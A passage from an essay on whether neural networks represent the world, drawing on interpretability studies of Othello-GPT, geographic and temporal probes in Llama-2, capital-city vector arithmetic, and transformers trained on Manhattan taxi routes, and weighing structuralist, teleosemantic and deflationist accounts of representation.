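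*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the probes were reading little more than which player had moved where. It uses a comparison board on which discs never change colour. This board is easier to work out from the moves and agrees with the real one on many squares, so a probe could score quite well by reading it instead. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. Most of the information lost by ignoring flips is therefore available in the activations.

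Nanda and colleagues warn that their result illustrates the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A person watching the game sees black and white discs, so those labels seemed natural. In another of their examples, a researcher finds a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. The researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance, but could equally call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation.

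The investigator's choice of labels therefore affected which vehicle the probes found and how simple the code looked, but it didn't make the result arbitrary. Some of the network's attention heads, which move information between positions, take in only the moves of the player about to move, and others take in only the opponent's. Researchers can observe this without training a probe on either set of labels. The rules also give a reason to prefer the labels "mine" and "yours", because a legal move always traps "yours" between two of "mine", whichever colour is playing.

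Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the "black/white" and "mine/yours" descriptions of the board, so both give the same position. Nanda and colleagues mainly discovered the format in which the network encodes that position. The network plays for neither side, so "mine" just means "belonging to whoever moves next".

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as someone following a game on paper would. Nanda and colleagues point out that to do so, it would need as many layers as there are moves, and a game can have 60.

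In 2024 a group of interpretability researchers traced some of how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. Their best guess was that it computes the colours of the discs with a bag of heuristics, meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer roughly follows the rule that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are that player's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result. The neuron does nothing for a similar line elsewhere on the board.

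The researchers found the same piecemeal organisation in how the model chooses moves. They found that about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal belong to groups that neurons in three of the later layers detect very accurately. The patterns in each group all make the same move legal. Other neurons respond to how far the game has gone, whatever the moves have been, which helps because edge squares are rarely playable early on. The researchers couldn't rule out that a more compact algorithm also operates.

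*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites their analysis as showing that the network's world model is fragmented. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating a model of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Both descriptions can be right, because hundreds of local rules can together produce one accurate record of the board, which later neurons can then use. The fragmentation is stronger evidence against the idea that the network has learned a general rule for flipping discs than against the idea that it has a model of the board.

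Rules that bypass the board would be more of a problem, and Nanda and colleagues found signs of them. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes read every square correctly with the earliest at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often as the board filled up. It still happened when the probes had to be correct only on the squares that make each move legal. Late in a game most empty squares are playable, so the network may need little more than a list of them. But editing the board worked in the second half of games too, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

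### Testing whether the board is coherent

Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that relies on the board should allow the same continuations whichever order was played. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on Li and colleagues' two trained networks, using a method they also applied to taxi routes. They scored how well each network treats identical boards alike and how well it distinguishes different ones, with 1 as a perfect score. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random and checked whether it could finish the game legally.

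| Measure | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Different boards, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games with 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games with 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

Precision is the fraction of the network's distinctions between boards that match real differences, and recall is the fraction of real differences that the network distinguishes. The network trained on random games passes every test in the table, although people often cite the paper as evidence against world models. The network trained on championship games fails badly.

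The score of 0.00 needs careful interpretation because it depends on a probability threshold. Vafa and colleagues counted a pair of games as a failure if any one of 30 sampled continuations contained a move to which the network gave less than 1% probability in the other game. A network that has learned how experts play will give many legal but weak moves a low probability, so small differences can push a legal move below 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* also calls such thresholds sensitive. But the threshold can't explain why the network soon lost the ability to continue legally when moves were replaced with other legal ones.

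Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They trained their own networks on 20 million games, including a 12-layer transformer whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time. In a test called the inductive bias probe, they then gave short openings random labels that depended only on the board, trained each network further on 100 examples, and looked at how it labelled other openings. Mamba, in the table, is a different network design that carries forward a running summary of the sequence.

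| Network | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba, no Othello training | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.682 | 0.728 |

Learning Othello made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. Mamba did improve at treating identical boards alike. Further analysis suggested that the networks were relying on which moves were legal rather than on the full board. The trained transformer scored 0.625 at separating boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 when two different boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Mamba networks to output the whole board, many of the boards contained mistakes but still had the correct set of legal moves.

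This is good evidence that the networks don't always rely on the full board when they generalise, but weaker evidence that they don't represent it. With random labels, two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to have opposite labels as two that have little in common. A network with an accurate record of all 64 squares might still generalise from one to the other because the records are nearly the same, and this would lower its score. That problem shouldn't arise when the boards are identical, so the 0.703 is harder to reconcile with an accurate record.

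In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues also found evidence pointing the other way when they trained the networks to answer ordinary questions about the position, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer already trained to predict Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy on that question, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Learning to predict moves had evidently given it a lot of information about the board, even though it didn't rely on that information when the labels were random and examples were few.

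### Other language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Models pretrained on ordinary language often did worse than models trained from scratch. When asked for two moves in a row, the models failed between 2.8% and 6.2% of the time, far more often than if each move had an independent error rate below 0.1%. They are apparently better at keeping track of a position than at looking ahead from it.

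To test whether the models had learned the same thing, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After the mapping, the average similarity ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%, depending on the pair of models and the training games. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

The comparison doesn't seem to provide stronger evidence, because it compares models with each other and not with the board. The models might be similar because they all respond to the same patterns in lists of moves. Each model had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, models trained on random games still predicted illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. BART and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97.2%, when about a third of each model's predictions were illegal, so what they shared can't have been an accurate board that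 both used well.

Yuan and Søgaard's figures help explain why the network trained on championship games is so fragile. Their models made illegal predictions 3.6% to 5.7% of the time after training from scratch on all the championship games, but 13.6% to 21.2% of the time after training on 200,000 random games, a larger set. Each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on. Expert play is easier to predict, so a network can avoid illegal moves in expert games without learning the board very well. The size of the training set may also explain much of the difference between Li and colleagues' two networks, since one was trained on nearly 180 times as many games as the other.

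### How the case does on the seven tests

The network trained on random games does well on most of the tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Readable | Yes. A linear probe reads up to 99.6% of squares. |
| 2. Absent from the input and controls | Mostly. The moves directly give the empty squares, but not the colours, and probes do much worse on untrained networks. |
| 3. Matching structure | Square by square, yes. The evidence about relations among squares is thin. |
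| 4. Used | Yes, even on unreachable boards, though shortcuts seem to help late in the game. |
| 5. Success depends on the match | Partly. Making the board wrong produces the expected illegal moves. None of these experiments corrected a board that the network had got wrong by itself. |
| 6. Survives changed conditions | Yes for a missing opening and replaced moves. Tests of learning new tasks gave mixed results on other networks. |
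| 7. Useful to the investigator | Yes. It led to simple edits whose effects researchers could predict. |

The championship network passes the first test less well and clearly fails the sixth. The claim that Othello-GPT has a world model is therefore too general, because two networks with the same design, trained on the same game, get different results.

A structuralist will be most interested in the third test. The experiments show that one direction corresponds to the state of D5 and another to the state of D6, which could amount to 64 separate detectors instead of a map. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights and saw a shape somewhat like the board's grid, but a jumbled grid also appeared for the untrained network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts, a distinction that separate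 probes for each square don't capture. It reports shared structure among those probes' directions, which is closer to what a structuralist needs.

Someone who follows Shea will also ask whether the network exploits a structural correspondence. A plausible candidate, similar to the rat's map, is a match between two relations. R holds among square directions when a later neuron responds to them in combination, and S holds among squares when they lie in a line that can make a move legal. The pattern neurons suggest that R largely matches S, which would explain how the network finds legal moves. But the experiments mostly changed the states of squares and left the relations unchanged. A better test would be to rewire a neuron to combine D5 with a square from a different line, then check whether the network makes the specific mistakes that the false line predicts. Until someone runs this test,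 there is good evidence that the network uses its record of the squares but only suggestive evidence that it uses a structural correspondence.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the network as having an internal model of the rules as well as the board. The local rules make this harder to accept, because they produce the right colours in most cases but nothing in them corresponds to the single rule that a player learns and applies anywhere on the board.

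A deflationist can accept all these causal findings and still find the board useful as a gloss. It lets a researcher describe hundreds of small rules by what they jointly achieve, and predict what an edit will do in an untested position. For Egan, the choice between "black" and "mine" can then depend on the researcher's purpose. "Mine" suits editing the network, and "black" suits comparing the network's record with a real game. The bag of heuristics would be the better description for explaining a rare illegal move.

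### Whether the network can be wrong about the board

The edited network is the clearest candidate for misrepresentation. The moves in its input put a black disc on D5, but the probes classify the disc as white, and the network's predictions fit a board where it is white. Under Harding's conditions, this is an error about the current game. It would also be one under Shea's, because training shaped the network to predict legal moves in the game it is given. Someone could instead describe the network as correctly following an imaginary position, which is how the researchers scored it. Egan would allow either description.

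Mistakes that the network makes by itself are more informative, because experimenters didn't cause them. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes become less accurate towards the end of a game. Suppose the probes classify a disc on H1 as "mine" when it is "yours", and the difference doesn't affect which moves are legal. The network has misrepresented H1 and still succeeded if its activations represent the board, but it has made no mistake if they represent only what matters for the next move. It is also possible that the network represented H1 correctly and the probe was wrong.

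Training doesn't settle which of these contents is correct, because it rewarded the network for predicting the next move and so did little to make it track H1 when H1 didn't affect that move. An intervention can't easily settle it either, since flipping a disc that affects no legal move should leave the output the same on both readings. The Mamba networks that gave the right moves with wrong boards raise the same difficulty. A structuralist can reasonably argue that the content includes the squares that affect the next move, because errors about those squares explain failures. For the other squares, the content may be indeterminate, much as it was for the frog.

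Changing the rules of the game could help show whether a network records the board, the moves so far or the legal moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games on the same board, each with its own starting position, test of which moves are legal and rule for updating the discs. The same moves can therefore lead to different boards in different games. Two games could share a test of legality but flip discs differently. If a network trained on both kept separate records of the discs after the same moves, even where the legal moves coincided, "the board" would describe those records better than "the moves so far" or "the legal moves".

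## Places, dates and capital cities in language models

Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves in a single game, but most language models learn from text that people have written about the world. As a result, if a network's activations for Lisbon lie close to those for Madrid, it is hard to tell whether they match the layout of Europe or the way people write about Portugal and Spain.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models that others had trained. They used three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and six of Pythia. Both families are old and small by current standards, so the results bear on what such experiments can establish but provide little evidence about what today's models know.

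### A map in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark gave each model one name at a time, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and recorded the activations at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of people, works and news stories. The table shows how well the probes did on names outside their training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

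| Predicted from the name | Names | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, whole world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
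| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of each network's layers and then levelled off. Small neural network probes did hardly better than linear ones. Putting a question about a place's location before its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name clearly reduced accuracy.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a high score doesn't require a map. Suppose the network only records which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then learn

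latitude ≈ 40 × (in Spain) + 36 × (in Japan) + 65 × (in Iceland) + …

where each bracket is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. The geography would be in the probe's weights, which it learned from the researchers' labels, and the network would contain only a list of countries.

To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country and then used them to locate places in that country. The error for each place was the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest Llama-2, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the training data. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from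 chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error, but a probe can interpolate most centuries from the ones before and after.

They called the result on countries weak evidence that the network had learned spatial features, because a hierarchy of regions could also produce it. For example, if the network had a direction for "in southern Europe", a probe trained without any Portuguese towns could still place Portugal near Spain.

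Colour is a smaller example of the same kind of match. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave three language models trained on text, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the similarities among the resulting activations with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates. Williams reports a modest but statistically significant match, meaning that colours closer together in CIELAB tended to produce more similar activations.

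### The map that was already in the text

People who write about neighbouring places use many of the same words, so a record of which words occur together may already contain a rough map. Li and colleagues, in their paper defining world models, give Gurnee and Tegmark's result as an example of this problem. They say it would take more work to show that the networks had learned their map, in the sense of "learned" that excludes whatever was already easy to read from the input.

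That sense depends on what counts as the input. A language model receives one stretch of text at a time, not a table of word counts. The name "Lisbon" alone does not indicate where Lisbon is, so the network must have learned the connection during training. The objection applies to the further claim that the network went beyond the statistics of its training text.

Researchers had been finding geography in those statistics for years. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from them, and in 2012 Louwerse and Benesh did something similar for Middle-earth using *The Lord of the Rings*. The second result shows that a map recovered from text can be of a place that doesn't exist. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compared three small language models with word2vec, a method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. The language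 models were no better at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the largest of those models was hundreds of times smaller than their own, and that other studies had covered only a few hundred famous cities. But they didn't try fixed word vectors on their own data.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used the same names and the same kind of probe, but replaced the network's activations with fixed vectors. He made one set by averaging the vectors of the words in each name. Another came from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own vector and so distinguishes places that share a name. The table covers the names that have all these vectors.

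| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Some of the words that made this possible are not geographical terms. The vectors for names of places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for names of places further west were closer to those for the names of American universities.

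Barenholtz also showed that a high R² means little for this task. A predictor that always guesses the average position of a place's country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than the largest Llama-2. When he left out whole continents, the predictions from every set of vectors, including Llama-2's, were worse than guessing the average position of the places left out.

Barenholtz also found that Llama-2's map contains more than a list of countries. After he removed everything in its activations that a linear function could predict from the country, a new probe still partly ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so Llama-2 holds some local geography that those vectors lack. Barenholtz claims that accurate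 probes can't separate a representation of the world from associations among words, not that language models have no world models. He also points out that the article vectors had an advantage, because they came from the encyclopedia that supplied the place names and already distinguished places with the same name.

### Why word statistics have the shape of a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how such a map could arise. They start from how strongly two words i and j are associated in a collection of text:

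association(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of finding each one. The association is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Methods such as word2vec in effect choose vectors whose dot products approximate these associations.

Now suppose that the association between two words for times of year depends only on how far apart those times are. To take an artificially simple case, let each season have an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. These vectors reproduce all the associations exactly:

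| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 0) |
| Summer | (0, 1) |
| Autumn | (−1, 0) |
| Winter | (0, −1) |

The dot product of the vectors for spring and summer is 0, for example, and that of spring and autumn is −1. The four points lie on a circle in the order of the seasons, although nothing in the method specifies that seasons come in a cycle. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that if associations depend only on distance, the vectors consist of waves. Slow waves rise and fall once over the whole range, and weaker, faster waves add detail. Months form a circle because the year repeats, whereas historical years, which don't repeat, form an open curve. A linear probe can recover a date or a coordinate because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line.

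The theory also fits maps fairly well. Karkada and colleagues calculated the pattern that 48 American states should form if their associations depended only on the distances between them. Word vectors and a large language model's activations showed similar patterns.

They then removed all co-occurrences between month names from the English Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a common verb.) The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the months' order comes from the rest of the vocabulary.

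This work supports Barenholtz's warning, but it also limits what the rival explanation shows. In the model Karkada and colleagues use to explain the surviving circle, the hidden variable behind the word counts is the time of year. People write about skiing in winter because that is when there is snow. If a network's map comes from word statistics, the network would have learned the same map from the same text even if the world had been different. But the text has its structure because the world does, so this doesn't show that the map has nothing to do with places.

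The theory covers fixed word vectors, so it only partly explains large models, which adjust each word's vector to its context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studies how the layers of real models transform this geometry, and finds that an average measure of attention is strongly correlated with word co-occurrence. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence from small models trained on child-directed speech, with one set of tokens for things in the surroundings and another for spoken words. Early in training, how much a thing in the surroundings helped the model predict its word depended on how often the two had occurred together. Later improvements followed those counts less closely. Such models may therefore start by learning co-occurrence and go on to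 learn other things as well.

### Whether the network uses the map

Barenholtz's comparison can't show what a network does with its activations. For that, researchers have to intervene.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as one of their probes. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19". Fixing this neuron at different values could change the decade the model predicted.

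They also switched off two neurons that tracked location and looked for the words in Wikipedia that became hardest to predict. For one neuron, many of these were in descriptions of climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For the other, they were often "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the tallest volcanoes there. These examples come from the ten largest effects for each neuron, so they don't show how much the neurons matter in general. They also don't settle what the neurons represent. A neuron that helps to predict climate codes might track latitude, or it might track how hot and wet a place is.

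Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2023, which Williams describes. In two language models, they moved the activations for a city's name towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates. Each model then had to complete a sentence saying which country the city was in. Moving the activations away made the answers much worse, and moving them closer made the answers slightly better.

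The small improvement is stronger evidence than the large decline, because a big enough push in any direction may damage a network's answers, but a random push shouldn't improve them. But the model only had to name a country, which a network with a list of countries and no map could also do. A better test would be to ask which of two cities in the same country is further north.

### The vector that turns a country into its capital

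Capital cities provide a different kind of evidence, because here researchers tested a relation between vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) had shown that fixed word vectors allow a kind of arithmetic:

Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that language models sometimes do something similar. They asked GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, for the capital of Poland, and converted the activations after each layer into a provisional answer. The answer was "Poland" for several layers, then changed abruptly to "Warsaw" at layer 19. Part of that layer had added a vector to the activations, and Merullo and colleagues extracted that vector.

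They then inserted this vector into texts that had nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. Left alone, the model would continue the pattern with "China". With the vector added in its later layers, it favoured "Beijing". The same vector worked for other countries:

activations for a country + capital vector ≈ activations for its capital

On average, the vector raised the right capital from about tenth to third among the model's predictions, but the right capital came first in only 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, compared with only 4% for a similar vector that turned words into capital letters. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, perhaps because its training text rarely mentioned them. Occasionally the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna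 for Armenia. The capital-city vector worked less well in GPT-J, a larger model, than in GPT-2 Medium.

The mechanism seems to be for recalling answers that the prompt does not contain. When the prompt already contained the answer, the model could copy it and did well even without the parts of the network that supply such vectors. The models also did not appear to use the mechanism for relations in which one thing goes with several others. Arithmetic with fixed word vectors tends to fail on these relations too.

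For a structuralist, this comes closer to meeting Shea's exploitation condition than anything the map experiments found. One vector can work for many countries only if each capital lies in roughly the same direction from its country, so the model's success in those cases depends on how its vectors are related. Williams speculates that the network works out the step from "France" to "Paris" in the prompt's example and applies it to "Poland". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the network could have stored a general "capital" vector during training and added it without comparing anything.

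If the network does exploit a regular relation among its vectors, that answers Williams's question about causal sensitivity but leaves open his question about success. The pairs of vectors match pairs of countries and capitals, but they also match pairs of words that often occur together. Either match might explain why the model does well.

### The octopus and the capital of Poland

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text has no access to what the text is about. They imagined two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never seen either island, so when the speaker mentions coconuts, the octopus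 has no way to connect the signal to coconuts.

Some philosophers answer that structure can supply the connection. If the octopus's internal states are related to one another as things on the islands are, then those states may be about those things. There is some evidence that text carries enough structure to identify what words refer to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that matched ten categories of images to their names using only similarities within a vision model and within a language model. The experiment used no images paired with their names, and 51.1% of its classifications were correct, compared with 10% by chance. An octopus whose internal states had that much structure might quickly learn which things were coconuts if it came ashore.

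Williams also requires the match to explain the system's success at its task, and the octopus's task seems to concern signals rather than coconuts. Whether a similar match in a language model counts as representation therefore depends on what the model's task is.

He illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a short while few people hear about it and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. A language model trained before the move answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital of Poland, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

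On Shea's account the model's history settles which task it has. Williams applies this to the two main stages of training:

- In pre-training, the procedure rewards the model for predicting what people actually wrote, even when it is false. Success is therefore a probable continuation, and "Warsaw" is still correct.
- In training from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, often for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to imitate their preferences, and its scores are used as rewards. True answers tend to win because they are true, so success can include getting the facts right, and "Warsaw" is now a mistake.

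A model's training task doesn't by itself determine what its internal states represent. A model that only predicts text might still use an accurate internal map to do so. For instance, to continue a story told by someone bad at geography, it might compute the right answer first and then depart from it. Williams therefore proposes an experiment on cases where the words that most often occur together don't match the facts. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often. Researchers could adjust a layer so that its relations fit either the real capitals or the word counts better, and see which change improves performance more. They would measure performance by how well the model predicts text if it has only had pre-training, and by how often it is right if it has been trained on feedback.

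Neither Chen's team nor Merullo's made this comparison. Chen's team also scored its models by whether their answers were true, which on Williams's view is the wrong standard for models that had only learned to predict words.

### What training selected for

Theories like Shea's are teleosemantic, meaning that they take what a state represents to depend on what selection or learning shaped it to do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models do well on the leading theories of representation and that there is strong evidence they represent the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes this on teleosemantic grounds. It argues that pre-training shapes a model's activations to track co-occurrence statistics, so those statistics are what the activations represent. Fine-tuning, which includes training on feedback, then redirects the activations towards the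 beliefs people express in texts and ratings, so neither stage tests them against the world itself.

If the raters in the Polish example haven't heard about the move, they will reward "Warsaw" and penalise "Kraków". Training on their feedback would make the model agree with them, whether or not they were right. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related point in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. Teleosemantics became plausible as a theory of animals, which evolved to feed and to flee, but he argues that a language model's history connects it to the world only indirectly, through the people who rate it.

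The best reply starts from *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in which Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can meet both teleosemantic conditions: its states can carry information about the world, and training can give them the function of carrying it. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains their view, training from feedback requires a model to bring its outputs into line with how things are. On this reply, the training works through human beliefs, but the model need not represent those beliefs. A rat learns where food is partly because food tastes good. An experimenter can fool it with a calorie-free sweetener, yet few people conclude that the rat's map shows the location of tastes. Similarly, if raters check the facts before they choose, the facts affect what the model learns by way of the raters' beliefs.

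This answers the claim that selection by raters can never be selection for truth, but it doesn't show that any particular state was selected for truth. Where raters share a mistake, their beliefs, not the truth, explain what the model learned. The case for content about the world is therefore strongest on subjects that raters can easily check.

Gurnee and Tegmark used versions of Llama-2 without feedback training, and GPT-2 Medium and Pythia never had any. The reply that appeals to human feedback therefore doesn't apply to the maps and capital cities that people cite as evidence. For those models, a defender has to say that predicting text was itself a way of tracking the world, since people mostly wrote that Warsaw was Poland's capital because it was. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* observes that many of our own links to what we talk about also depend on other people's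 words. That is a fair point about reference, but a person who learned the capital from a book usually has some further use for the fact, such as buying a train ticket, and pre-training gives a model no such use.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have competence relevant to the world, and even understanding, without states directed at the world, which would make the question of representation less important. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, separates what a model's states are about from whether the model can correct its errors. Even if the states are about Poland, nothing in a finished network changes when the Polish government moves to another city. The network inherits corrections that people made before its training ended, but it needs a current source of evidence, such as a search tool, to discover a new error. A user who knew what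 "Warsaw" is about inside the network therefore still wouldn't know whether to rely on its answer about Poland's capital.

### How a deflationist treats the dispute

Candidates for what the activations represent include where a place is, which country it is in, how people write about it and what raters believe about it. Egan would first ask which of these the causal facts rule out. Barenholtz's results suggest that "country" does not completely describe what Llama-2's activations carry, because some order remains within countries. Williams's experiment on Canberra and Sydney could count against other candidates. If fitting the activations to real capitals made no difference but fitting them to word counts did, calling them a map of capitals would lead to false predictions about how the model behaves.

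If several descriptions still fit after such experiments, Egan would let people's purposes decide. An engineer trying to correct wrong answers about places has reason to describe the activations geographically. A researcher asking why a model says "Sydney" will do better to describe them by the company that words keep. The Polish example needs no single verdict either, since "Warsaw" is an error for someone using the model as a reference book and a success for someone studying how it predicts text. (Williams calls contents about text more "deflationary" than contents about the world, but he means that they are more modest, and his question is still which of them is real.)

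In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant applies the philosophy of scientific models to whole networks. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers define, rather than directly representing the world, and that people mostly use it to generate invented examples of that class. This fits how a chatbot's makers use it. Gurnee and Tegmark used Llama-2 differently, and by Suárez's conditions their probe's map could represent the Earth for anyone who draws conclusions from it. The map from the smallest Llama-2 has a typical error of about 760 km, so it would usually let them conclude that Lisbon is in Europe, but it would be little help in deciding whether Lisbon is north of Madrid.

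A structuralist will object that if someone asks for the capital of Poland after the move and is told "Warsaw", the answer is wrong, whatever anyone's purposes are. The deflationist can agree. The way English speakers use the words "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" makes that sentence false after the move, regardless of what the activations that produced it were about.

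## Manhattan taxi routes and the map recovered from a network

Street directions are easier to check than text about cities, because at any intersection a turn either exists or doesn't. In the 2024 paper that includes their Othello tests, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers only on directions for rides through Manhattan, then tested whether the networks had recovered the street map.

### The rides and the networks

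Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, the moves between them as compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. They generated the routes in three ways and trained a separate network on each set.

| Training data | How they made the routes | Routes | Tokens | Weights in the network |
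|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route between the ends of a real taxi ride | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, with streets lengthened at random to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | Random legal turns from a random start | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

All three networks did well on the usual measures. Their most probable next move was legal nearly 100% of the time. For origin-destination pairs not in the training data, they produced valid routes in 96% to 99% of cases, and the shortest-paths network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection from the last layer with 91% accuracy for shortest paths, 92% for noisy shortest paths and 99% for random walks, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

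### Same place, same continuations

A program can make legal moves in a game without keeping track of the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full before the end of the game. The program would therefore look almost perfect on a test that checks one move at a time.

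Their own test looks further ahead. It relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, which implies that two states of a system like this one differ only if some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. A network that has recovered the map should therefore meet two requirements:

- After two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, it should allow the same continuations.
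- After routes to different intersections, it should allow different continuations, and the differences should be the real ones.

A hypothetical town has four intersections at the corners of a square. Two-way streets run along the west, south and east sides, and no street runs along the north side.

| Intersection | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A (north-west) | South to C |
| B (north-east) | South to D |
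| C (south-west) | North to A, east to D |
| D (south-east) | North to B, west to C |

A taxi that starts at C can go north and south, or east and west, and either route brings it back to C. The compression measure checks whether the network treats the two routes alike:

1. Give the network the first route and let it generate a continuation, using only moves to which it gives more than 1% probability. Suppose it produces "east, north".
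2. Give it the second route followed by the same continuation, and check that every move still gets more than 1%.
3. Do this for 30 continuations. The pair of routes passes only if every move in all of them passes.

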